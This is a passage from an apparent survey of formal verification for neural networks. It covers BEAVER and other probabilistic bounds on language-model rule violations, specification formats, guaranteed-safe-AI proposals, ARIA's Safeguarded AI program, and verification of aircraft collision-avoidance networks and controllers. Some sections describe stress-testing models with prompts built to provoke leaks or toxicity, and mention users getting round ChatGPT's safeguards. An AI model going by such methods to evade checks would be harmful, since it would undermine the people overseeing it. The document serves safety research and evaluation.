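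BEAVER always continues the most probable unfinished text. It stops when every unresolved text has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, which is 0.08 in the example. Adding tokens never makes a text more probable, so any search of this kind must continue every text above the tolerance. BEAVER continues only those texts, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order reaches the same tolerance in fewer runs.

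The same reasoning caps the total number of runs. The probabilities of texts of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can each have a probability above 0.001. With replies of up to 32 tokens, the search needs fewer than 32,000 runs, regardless of the model's parameter count or vocabulary size. A full vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would still produce an unwieldy number of branches, so BEAVER keeps at most 500 continuations at each step. It counts the discarded probability as unresolved, which keeps the limits valid.

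### Results for models of 4 to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models and three rules. The rules forbade revealing real e-mail addresses from a leaked collection, writing code that a security checker flags, and producing text that a classifier rates as toxic. Each test used 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions designed to provoke a violation. BEAVER labeled a prompt "risky" if it could prove that the model breaks the rule more than 10 percent of the time, and "safe" if it could prove that the model doesn't.

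| Model | Parameters | Runs per prompt, e-mail addresses | Runs per prompt, toxicity | Toxicity results: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 16 | 560 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 17 | 595 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 26 | 447 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 20 | 579 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 15 | 511 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

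The number of runs did not rise with model size, and the largest model needed slightly fewer than the smallest on both tasks. But each run takes more computation on a larger model, and the 70-billion-parameter model needed two H100 GPUs instead of one. For the code and toxicity rules, a prompt took about two minutes on average with 32 prompts running at once, and a full set of 300 took less than 25 minutes. On the toxicity task, the classifier that judged the replies took 73 percent of the time, so speeding up the language model would have helped only a little.

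BEAVER also needed fewer runs than a program that drew random replies and added up the probabilities of the different ones it saw, a method that gives valid limits too. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the runs. On the much shorter e-mail replies, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

A stricter tolerance settles more prompts but soon takes many more runs. For the smaller Qwen3 model and the code rule, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99 out of 300, but raised the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126. Good behavior can be especially hard to prove because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and if each is less likely than the tolerance, BEAVER leaves them all unresolved.

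Reply length is a bigger obstacle than model size, because the number of likely continuations grows with length. The tests cut replies off at 16 or 32 tokens and treated the shortened replies as complete, so a violation in the 33rd token wouldn't count. For two models that write out their reasoning before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 reasoning texts per prompt and calculated limits only for the answer that followed each one, so the limits don't cover reasoning texts outside the sample.

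The bounds also apply only to the model's unmodified probabilities. Many applications use settings that make likely tokens even likelier, which changes the probability of every reply. The probabilities can also vary slightly between runs on the same server, so the bounds are exact only for the probabilities returned in a given run. Wadhwa and colleagues mention this variation as one reason why two tests of the same model differed by up to two prompts in a category.

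BEAVER can handle such large models because it fixes the prompt. Every run gives definite numbers, so nothing inside the network needs approximating. A verifier could likewise check an image classifier of any size in a single run if the specification covered only one image. The difficulty in earlier sections came from proving something about a whole range of inputs at once, which BEAVER doesn't attempt.

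### Replies too rare to sample

For a well-trained model, the probability of a harmful reply may be too small to detect by sampling. If *n* random replies contain no violation, a standard formula called the Clopper–Pearson interval gives, with 95 percent confidence,

probability of a violation ≤ 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

Twelve clean replies show only that the probability of a violation is below about 26 percent. Getting this upper limit down to one in a million takes about 3.7 million clean replies. The formula doesn't include model size, but its lower limit stays at zero until a violation turns up.

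Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for violations deliberately. In the door-code example, finding the branch "It's 4921" proves that the chance of a leak is at least 12 percent, whatever the other branches contain. Such branches are hard to find when they are rare, so the team compared a model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies, then gave priority to likely texts whose activity resembled the harmful group. If this guide is poor, the search finds less and the lower limit is weaker but still valid.

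Tests of the method in July 2026 used models that included Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-4. Each test covered several settings for randomness and took about an hour on one H100 GPU. For one request for help with a crime, a search that generated 1,000 tokens proved that Llama's probability of a harmful reply was at least 1.3 in a million. Random sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful replies and could show only that the probability was below 10 percent, so the true value could be anywhere between those two bounds.

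Some of the lower limits were much smaller, down to about 10⁻³⁴. A limit that small proves that a reply is possible but gives no useful idea of how likely it is. In three of the four experiments, the check was only a short list of forbidden words, so a reply could count as harmful for mentioning one of them in passing.

The method can show that a prompt is risky but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented it and tested it on 50 toxicity prompts with the same budget as BEAVER. For the Gemma model, it proved 20 of the prompts risky, and BEAVER proved 47.

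### From one prompt to many

To estimate how a model behaves across a large collection of prompts, a developer can test it on a random sample of them. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing such collections, with the prompts drawn from a graph. In one example, each node is a question and links join questions with related meanings, so a random path through the graph produces a coherent conversation. The program draws independent samples, checks the model's replies and calculates a confidence interval.

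The guarantee depends on the number of prompts in the sample, not on the size of the model. If 300 random prompts all produce acceptable replies, the formula above gives an upper limit of 1.2 percent on the failure rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,700 prompts. The method needs only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

One of the main results is that the image-and-text model Qwen-VL gave an unsafe or incorrect answer at least 90 percent of the time for driving scenes that involved a right turn in the rain. In another test, Chaudhary and colleagues combined their language with BEAVER and found, with 95 percent confidence, that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private e-mail information.

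Wadhwa and colleagues made similar calculations from their own 300 prompts. They found, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 42 percent of the 10,000 prompts in their e-mail collection are risky for each of the five models. They built the collection by combining each of 50 requests with 200 sets of instructions. A different collection would give a different percentage, even for the same model and rule.

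Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical guarantees of this kind are the strongest possible for models in real use. In their view, methods that analyze the weights don't scale, lose too much precision and can't be used on models whose weights are secret. They also call the usual properties in transformer verification toy specifications, such as robustness to word substitutions from a list. But their e-mail test relies on BEAVER's exact limits for each prompt, so the best available guarantee can combine proof and sampling.

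Random sampling gives little protection against an attacker, who looks for the worst prompt instead of drawing one at random. If one prompt in 10,000 defeats the model, a random sample of 300 will contain no such prompt about 97 percent of the time.

### Translating a transformer into an automaton

Another proposal is to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler model. The automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads a text. It multiplies the weights of the moves along each possible route, then adds up the products. Established algorithms can compare two automata or check their properties.

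Agarwal and colleagues describe a two-step method for translating a one-layer transformer into an automaton. The first step rewrites attention as a network that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals of the softmax numerator and denominator. These totals depend on the last token's query, so the network must be given that token before it starts, or keep separate totals for every token in the vocabulary. The second step builds a table with a row and a column for every short text. Each cell contains the model's output for the row's text followed by the column's text. If the table has a simple enough pattern, standard linear algebra can extract an automaton from it.

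The table grows quickly with vocabulary size and text length. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens and texts of up to three tokens, it has 1,111 rows and about 1.2 million cells. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and texts of only two tokens, it has 2.5 billion rows and about 6 × 10¹⁸ cells. Its size doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer because the table would be too large.

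### What the costs depend on

| Method | Models | What it establishes | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact softmax bound | One block, up to 32 numbers per token | Robustness around one image | Bounding scores, values and later layers |
| Compact proof | 8,320 parameters | Minimum average accuracy over all inputs | Vocabulary, input length, width |
| BEAVER | 4 to 70 billion parameters | Upper and lower limits for one prompt | Number of likely replies, tolerance, reply length |
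| Guided search | 3 billion parameters and more | Minimum chance of a violation for one prompt | Number of tokens explored |
| Lumos | 4 billion parameters, among others | Confidence interval for a collection of prompts | Number of prompts sampled |
| Weighted automaton | None yet | Approximate copy of a one-layer transformer | Vocabulary raised to the power of text length |

For the three methods that work on large language models, adding parameters makes each run of the model slower but doesn't directly increase the number of runs. The compute needed to generate a guarantee therefore grows roughly in line with the compute needed to use the model, as it does for randomized smoothing.

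None of the six shows that a large language model obeys a rule for every prompt. The results also apply only to the exact weights the researchers tested, so further training would require a new proof. And each result depends on the program that judges the replies, which may be a poor measure of what people mean by "harmless".

Running BEAVER on every possible prompt would take too long, even if the prompts were very short. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token prompts. In the toxicity tests, BEAVER finished about one prompt every four seconds when many ran in parallel. At that speed, checking all the two-token prompts would take more than 300 years.

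## Which properties can be written down

In the BEAVER tests, each rule was a program that checked a finished reply. Most verifiers accept only a narrower kind of specification, a set of inequalities on a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Many useful properties of controllers and database software fit this form. Properties of pictures and sentences usually fit it only approximately, and nobody knows how to write down some of the properties that people most want from language models.

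### Monotonicity, stability and safety

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) sorts specifications into three kinds. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, rely only on the distance between inputs. Domain-specific properties rely on what the inputs mean. For example, a collision-avoidance network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Hyper-properties must hold for every possible input, and many of them compare the network's outputs for two inputs.

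One such comparison is monotonicity, which the competition's NN4Sys benchmark tests on networks used in databases. A database estimates how many rows a query will return so that it can choose a cheap way to run the query. A search for orders from January to June must return at least as many rows as a search from January to March, so the estimate shouldn't fall when the query becomes broader. Kaulen and colleagues describe the requirement as a larger output for a larger input. For any inputs *x* and *x*′,

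if *x* ≤ *x*′, then *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′)

A counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of inputs, so the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network together. The sensor network is monotonic because it outputs the larger of two readings, and raising a reading never lowers that output. But if both readings range from 0 to 1, bounding each copy separately shows only that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, which doesn't rule out a lower output for the higher readings.

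For a controller, a common goal is stability, which means that the system settles toward a target state. The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function *V*, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers *V*, the system cannot drift away. For example, if each step halves a number *x* and *V* = *x*², each step cuts *V* to a quarter. The specification is

*V*(next state) < *V*(*x*) for every state *x* with *c*₁ < *V*(*x*) < *c*₂

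The competition's 275-parameter drone network has specifications for randomly chosen rings of this form. The benchmark models the drone's motion with a small network trained to approximate the physics, so a proof applies to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

The cersyve benchmark covers nine control tasks and requires a safety certificate, a network that marks some states as safe. Every marked state must obey the safety rule, and the controller must keep the system in marked states once it starts in one. Both conditions must hold over the entire bounded range of states. A system that starts in a marked state then never breaks the rule. Suppose a car must not hit a wall. The certificate must exclude states in which the car hasn't hit the wall but can no longer stop in time. If the car can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 10 meters to stop from 10 m/s, so the certificate can't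 mark that speed as safe at any shorter distance.

### What the VNN-LIB format allows

Most verifiers read specifications in a standard format called VNN-LIB and networks in a separate format called ONNX. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. For the sensor network with readings of (0.5, 0.2) that may each move by 0.3, it would contain these conditions:

0.2 ≤ *X*₀ ≤ 0.8, −0.1 ≤ *X*₁ ≤ 0.5, *Y*₀ > 1

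If no input satisfies all the conditions, the device stays silent over the whole range. Conditions can be joined with "and" and "or", so one file can cover several boxes of inputs or several kinds of wrong answer. But the format is wordy. Cordeiro and colleagues give an image-robustness property that fits on one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could refer to only one network, with one input and one output, so benchmark designers often changed the network to suit the format. The rules in a benchmark on electrical grids involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the designers built the rules into the network as extra layers. Another benchmark compares a controller's output with a formula that depends on its input, so its designers added a connection that copies the input to the output. The NN4Sys team trained a single larger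 network to replace a database index's tree of small networks, because verifiers couldn't easily handle the step that chooses between networks.

These workarounds greatly extend what people can specify, but the network they verify is no longer exactly the one they deploy. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of merging several networks into one file. It also points out that VNN-LIB 1.0 never formally defined its grammar or meaning, so different verifiers adopted incompatible variants.

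Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard allows several networks in one specification, several inputs and outputs per network, and conditions on hidden layers (Daggitt, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, December 2025). To specify monotonicity, a user can declare two networks and mark them as equal, which lets a verifier reuse bounds from one copy for the other. A user can also mark two networks as having the same structure but different weights, which helps in comparing a network with a compressed or retrained version.

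The new version also requires users to state the type of number. A specification can use 32-bit floating-point numbers, as the deployed network might, or a type called "real", which explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues formalized the whole standard in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs.

A VNN-LIB file can still describe a counterexample only as an input that satisfies a list of conditions. Suppose a bank wants to guarantee that every rejected loan applicant could get approval at some higher income. A counterexample would be a rejected applicant whom the network would also reject at every higher income, and the format cannot express "at every higher income" as a condition.

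### Single points and whole input spaces

A proof of local robustness covers only inputs close to one known example. Suppose a verifier proves that a digit classifier recognizes a particular handwritten 7 even if every pixel changes by up to 0.1. Another person's 7 will almost always differ by more than that in some pixel, because some pixels at the edges of strokes will be black in one picture and white in the other, so the proof gives no guarantee for it. Proving robustness around every training image wouldn't help unless the new picture fell inside one of the small regions those proofs cover.

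Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover everything the network will encounter in use, but in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. People therefore usually write specifications for small regions around known examples instead.

Local proofs give statistical information about new inputs. If a verifier proves robustness on 550 of 1,000 randomly chosen test images, it can probably do the same for between 52 and 58 percent of new images from the same source. This estimate doesn't identify which new images are robust, and it may be wrong if the source changes. To get a guarantee for a particular new image, a system has to run the verifier on it when it arrives, which takes little computation for Lipschitz-bounded classifiers.

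Ordinary robustness can't be extended to the whole input space, because any useful classifier must change its answer somewhere. The sensor network, for example, correctly gives different answers for outputs of 0.99 and 1.01. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a weaker property that allows changes close to the boundary between answers. For the sensor network, it could require that moving each reading by up to 0.1 never changes the answer if the output starts at 0.9 or below, or above 1.1. This holds for every pair of readings, because the larger reading can move by at most 0.1.

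Whole-space specifications are easiest to write for controllers. The cersyve tasks have only two to six state variables, each with a known range, so a box can contain every state of interest. For an image classifier, a box containing every possible photograph would consist almost entirely of noise, which has no correct label.

### Camera movements as boxes of pixels

The indoor object classifiers in the competition come from a benchmark called MetaRoom, which tries to specify more realistic changes to an image than altering pixels separately. Its designers used a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate what a camera would see as it moved or turned. They recorded the lowest and highest value each pixel took during the movement, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same for every image within those limits.

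As the camera moves along a line, its position on that line determines the whole image. But the box lets every pixel value vary separately, so it includes many images that no camera position could produce. A verifier may then find a counterexample that could never occur.

A robot moving at one meter per second travels a hundredth of a millimeter, the smallest radius, in ten microseconds. Covering one meter of travel with regions of that radius would take about 50,000 specifications, without allowing for turns. The competition's 99 percent settlement rate on these networks therefore doesn't establish that a moving robot would recognize objects reliably.

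Another approach is to make an image generator part of the network. In one benchmark, the generator slants a handwritten digit and passes the result to a classifier, and the specification limits the numbers that control the slant. This keeps the pixels consistent with one another, but the proof covers only the distortions that the generator can produce.

### Sentences as boxes in embedding space

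The safeNLP benchmark is an attempt to specify meaning. One of its two classifiers detects when a user asks whether a chatbot is a machine, since EU law requires an honest answer. The other deals with medical questions. Sentence-BERT, a language model, converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small classifier then takes 30 numbers per sentence as input.

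To write a specification, the designers took a sentence that the classifier should detect and generated variations with typing errors, changed words and different phrasings. They converted all of these into embeddings and drew the smallest box that contained them. A proof shows that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly.

A simplified case with two numbers per sentence shows the problem. Suppose the embeddings are:

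| Sentence | Embedding | Inside the box? |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a robot?" | (0.2, 0.7) | Yes, used to draw it |
| "are u a robot" | (0.3, 0.6) | Yes, used to draw it |
| "Am I talking to a machine?" | (0.5, 0.9) | Yes, used to draw it |
| "Is there a person on the other end?" | (0.6, 0.8) | No |
| "Do you own a robot?" | (0.4, 0.7) | Yes |

The box runs from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first number and from 0.6 to 0.9 in the second. The fourth sentence means the same as the first three but lies outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it. Any classifier that satisfies the specification mislabels the fifth sentence, which lies inside the box but has a different meaning. Most other points in the box don't correspond to any sentence.

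A 30-dimensional box has 60 sides but more than a billion corners. At most 60 sentences determine where the sides are, and very few corners can be near any of those sentences. A larger box would include more rephrasings, but also more unrelated sentences. The proof also leaves out Sentence-BERT, so the guarantee might not cover a new spelling that produces an unexpected embedding.

Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference between real-world objects and the numbers that represent them the embedding gap. The gap also affects much simpler data. If a network represents "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, people often have a verifier check every value in between, and it may report a counterexample at 0.97, which represents neither answer. Allowing only 0 and 1 is exact, but 20 such inputs have about a million combinations. Closing the gap requires a separate proof that the property of the numbers implies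 the intended property of the objects. The specification language Vehicle supports such proofs, but only when someone can define the conversion between objects and numbers mathematically.

### Is specification the real limit?

These difficulties suggest that large models are hard to verify mainly because people use them for open-ended tasks. A collision rule can be a few inequalities about distance, angle and speed, but "gives no harmful advice" has no such form, even for a very small chatbot. Chaudhary and colleagues similarly note that many of the properties people want from language models come from human ethics and are "not inherently formal".

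The sentence classifiers are good evidence for this view. They are tiny, and the best verifier settled every instance in both years. Yet the proofs don't establish that the classifiers recognize every way of asking the question, and making the networks even smaller wouldn't change that.

Even when a property is specified exactly, the number of possible inputs and the difficulty of bounding attention still make it hard to verify. BEAVER's rule against revealing e-mail addresses from a known list can be written as a short program, but nobody has proved that even a 4-billion-parameter model obeys it for every prompt. The competition's small vision transformers are also tested against an exact robustness property, but even the best verifier left many of their instances unresolved.

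One problem can also turn into the other. If nobody can define "harmful", a developer could train a second network to recognize harm and require the harm score it gives to stay low. This makes the property precise, but the verifier has to analyze both networks together. The proof is also of little use if the second network misses some kinds of harmful advice.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

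*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for proving properties of much more capable systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

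The full framework differs from most of the specifications described so far mainly in having a world model. Those specifications relate a network's inputs only to its outputs, but whether advice is harmful depends on what happens when somebody follows it. The drone and cersyve benchmarks are small examples of the full framework, because they include a model of how the system moves.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

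They use harmful advice as an example of a difficult specification. Defining harm by its consequences requires a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. Even then, people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure can stand in for harm, but a system that optimizes strongly for the measure may satisfy it and still cause harm. For example, a ban on naming poisons would block safety warnings but allow poisoning instructions that use a nickname for the poison.

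They suggest several ways to make the task easier. Developers can specify the behavior of a whole system even when they can't specify each part. Nobody can write down exactly which images contain a pedestrian, but a rule about how close a car may come to one is much easier to state. A monitor can check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a simpler backup controller if they don't. Some valuable rules are narrow, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesizer provably reject requests for certain pathogens.

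Another option is to replace the network with ordinary software. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by Max Tegmark, one of the framework's authors, describes a tool that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program to do the same thing. The team then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as drugs are. But addition has a complete one-line specification, so this success doesn't show how to handle tasks that lack one.

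### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some of the biological modeling such proposals require is a thousand years of progress away. In the DNA example, refusing sequences on a list is easy to specify, but deciding whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous requires biological knowledge that nobody has.

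Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps still guarantees safety with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

This is a sound way to account for errors, but the guarantee weakens quickly. With an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, it falls to about 37 percent after 1,000 steps. Someone also has to establish the error rate, which is difficult in situations that have never occurred.

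Their second reply is that an AI system that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a plan needs to work along only one path, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong.

Finally, they point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then check the assumptions. However, stating a false assumption explicitly doesn't make it less dangerous, and a formal proof may give people too much confidence in it.

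Hatfield-Dodds also distinguishes verifying AI systems from using AI to write verified software. He broadly supports using AI this way, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety, partly because verified tools alone couldn't compete with generally capable AI.

### From verified AI to verified software

The largest test of these ideas in the sources above, the Safeguarded AI program, has moved toward verified software. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the program in 2024 under Dalrymple. One aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's outputs against a specification.

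In November 2025, the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the program. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the abilities needed anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

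Ammann, the program's new director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The agency moved £18 million from training specialized models to building tools for mathematical modeling and proof. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the program now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Software is a more promising target because engineers already know how to specify many of its properties. In an earlier American program, verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that carried people.

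The program still aims to cover systems that contain neural networks, such as a controller for a power grid, before it ends in late 2027. Ammann expects AI to find more of the proofs, which would leave people to check mainly the specifications and their assumptions. Part of the funding therefore goes to tools for finding edge cases and hidden assumptions, and to research on how the people affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable.

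## Small networks in aircraft, controllers and embedded code

Engineers build small neural networks to advise aircraft, plan maintenance and steer machines. These networks are the most favorable case for verification because they often have few inputs and the rules they must satisfy can usually be written in standard verification formats. Current verifiers can settle most questions about such a network in isolation. They do less well when the network repeatedly controls a moving machine, and much worse on the code that runs the network.

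### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that chooses among five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right. Each network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

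The standard benchmark has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 instances. Kaulen and colleagues note that early verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, three verifiers settled all 186, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. One of the three, nnenum, ran on a machine without a GPU.

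Commercial software can now do most of this too. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example in the MATLAB documentation, tries to prove a property for a whole box of inputs. If that fails, it searches for a counterexample, then cuts the box in half and tries again. This works well partly because there are only five inputs to divide. The table gives its results for seven of the ten properties.

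| Situation | Requirement | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never ranks last | 4 | 39 | 2 |
| Other aircraft straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
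| Other aircraft far enough away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other aircraft near, previous advice "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other aircraft distant, previous advice "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### What a refuted property means

The two properties with refutations in the table account for 42 of the 47 in the competition. Neither is clear evidence of danger.

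The property that fails on 39 networks covers cases where another aircraft is at least 17 kilometers away and the drone is flying at more than 95 percent of the highest speed the networks accept. If a network ranks "clear of conflict" last in such a case, it will recommend an unnecessary turn, but a collision would not be imminent.

The three failures with an approaching aircraft look more serious, because the network gives no warning. But all three networks are for cases where the aircraft will stay at different heights for a long time, so "Clear of conflict" may be the right advice and the specification may be wrong. MathWorks points out that Katz and colleagues originally applied the first four properties to only some of the networks. The competition applies them to all 45.

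A counterexample is also a single input, so it doesn't show how much of the input range is affected. Developers could find out by continuing to divide the range into boxes and recording the ones where they can prove the property holds.

Proofs also need careful reading, because they may cover few inputs or few networks. The property about an approaching aircraft covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a narrow range of directions, and high speeds. Together these make up about one forty-millionth of the networks' full input range. Another of the ten properties, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, covers the full range but for only one network.

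If a refutation reveals a real fault, developers can retrain the network and verify it again, or add a safeguard. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk from the aerospace company Collins, describes a fault and a safeguard. The verifier Marabou showed that a Boeing collision-avoidance network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

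The safeguard is a separate program that predicts where the network's plan and a backup plan would each take the aircraft, then chooses between them. Its developers tested it with a deliberately defective network. This design makes a fault in the network matter less, but the safeguard and the backup planner must be reliable.

### Bearings and certification

Collins also supplied the competition with three networks that estimate how long a mechanical part, such as a bearing, will last. Each network reads measurements from several sensors over time. Maintenance crews could use the estimates to replace parts when they are worn instead of on a fixed schedule.

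Kaulen and colleagues describe three kinds of property for these networks. Robustness limits how much the estimate may change when some readings change by 5 to 40 percent. Monotonicity requires, for example, that the estimate not rise when a reading that indicates wear rises. The third kind requires the estimate to stay in an expected range whenever the readings are in certain ranges.

The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, up to 20 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and 400 to 800 inputs. Even so, six of the seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2025, proving 39 properties and refuting 23. One reason may be that the robustness properties let only 2 to 16 inputs vary. The refutations are again ambiguous, because a 40 percent change in several readings could indicate real damage, in which case the estimate should change.

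These networks were the test case for a joint project between Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The project's report, published in April 2023, found that formal methods can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended, which are among EASA's certification objectives. EASA also says the tools need to scale better, especially for models with many inputs. The stakes were fairly low, because the networks' estimates were for maintenance on the ground. A separate EASA research project, launched in 2022, covers more demanding uses. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists its test cases as drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and maintenance inspection from images.

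The usual checks on aviation software reveal little about a neural network, so aviation needs new methods. Developers normally have to show that their tests exercise all of the code and that each part of it serves a stated requirement. But a few tests can exercise all of a network's code, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. Cofer therefore lists formal methods among the ways to rule out unintended behavior, along with traditional mathematical reasoning and extremely dense testing.

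Cofer thinks networks could meet even the highest assurance level, which applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic, but only if they are small or have simple inputs. "Simple inputs" here means a few sensor readings with known limits, and excludes images. Cofer also observes that tasks this simple often don't need a network, and that developers use one to save memory or computing time.

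### Networks inside control loops

A collision-avoidance network gives advice repeatedly, and each piece of advice changes the situation for the next one. Proving a property of a single answer therefore doesn't prove that the aircraft stay apart. To prove that, a verifier has to alternate between the network and a model of how the aircraft move, calculating a set that contains every state they could reach.

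The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests tools that do this. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, from July 2026. Four tools attempted 12 tasks with controllers of at most a thousand neurons. The table shows how long each of three tools needed for a proof.

| Task | Neurons in hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
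| Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead | about 100 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Steering a robot past an obstacle, robust training | 128 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Steering a robot past an obstacle, ordinary training | 128 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Bringing a four-rotor drone to a set height | 192 | 33 s | 58 min | not proved |
| Docking a spacecraft | 512 | not proved | no result | not proved |

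The two robot controllers are the same size, but CORA took about 180 times as long on the one with ordinary training. CROWN-Reach had to divide the possible starting positions into 640 parts for that controller and only 25 for the other. As with image classifiers, training can affect how hard a network is to verify far more than size does.

Several proofs succeeded only for a smaller set of starting states. JuliaReach verified the drone controller when each starting range was cut to a hundredth of its width, and the docking controller when the range of starting speeds was halved. CORA verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart only after all the starting ranges were cut to 40 percent of their width.

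The docking task has gone unsolved for another year. Sasaki and colleagues consider the controller and the spacecraft's motion relatively simple, and attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety rule. The rule's speed limit rises steadily with distance to the target, but calculating speed and distance involves squares and square roots.

Another task involves a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots whether to climb or descend. It has nine networks, each with 100 neurons in its hidden layers. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for the next ten seconds. The results depended on how fast the pilot's aircraft was descending at the start:

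| Initial descent | Pilot accelerates moderately | Pilot chooses the worst allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 feet per second | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 feet per second | Refuted | Refuted |

The networks are the same in all eight cases, so the safety of the whole system also depends on the pilot. But even these refutations are not near-collisions, which also require the aircraft to be close horizontally. When the ten seconds end, the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from being that close.

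The result of verification also depends on how the machine is modeled. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. For a controller that swings a pendulum toward the upright position, the other three tools proved the property with fixed intervals, while immrax found a violation. Both results can be right because they describe different systems.

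### Why errors build up in a tiny network

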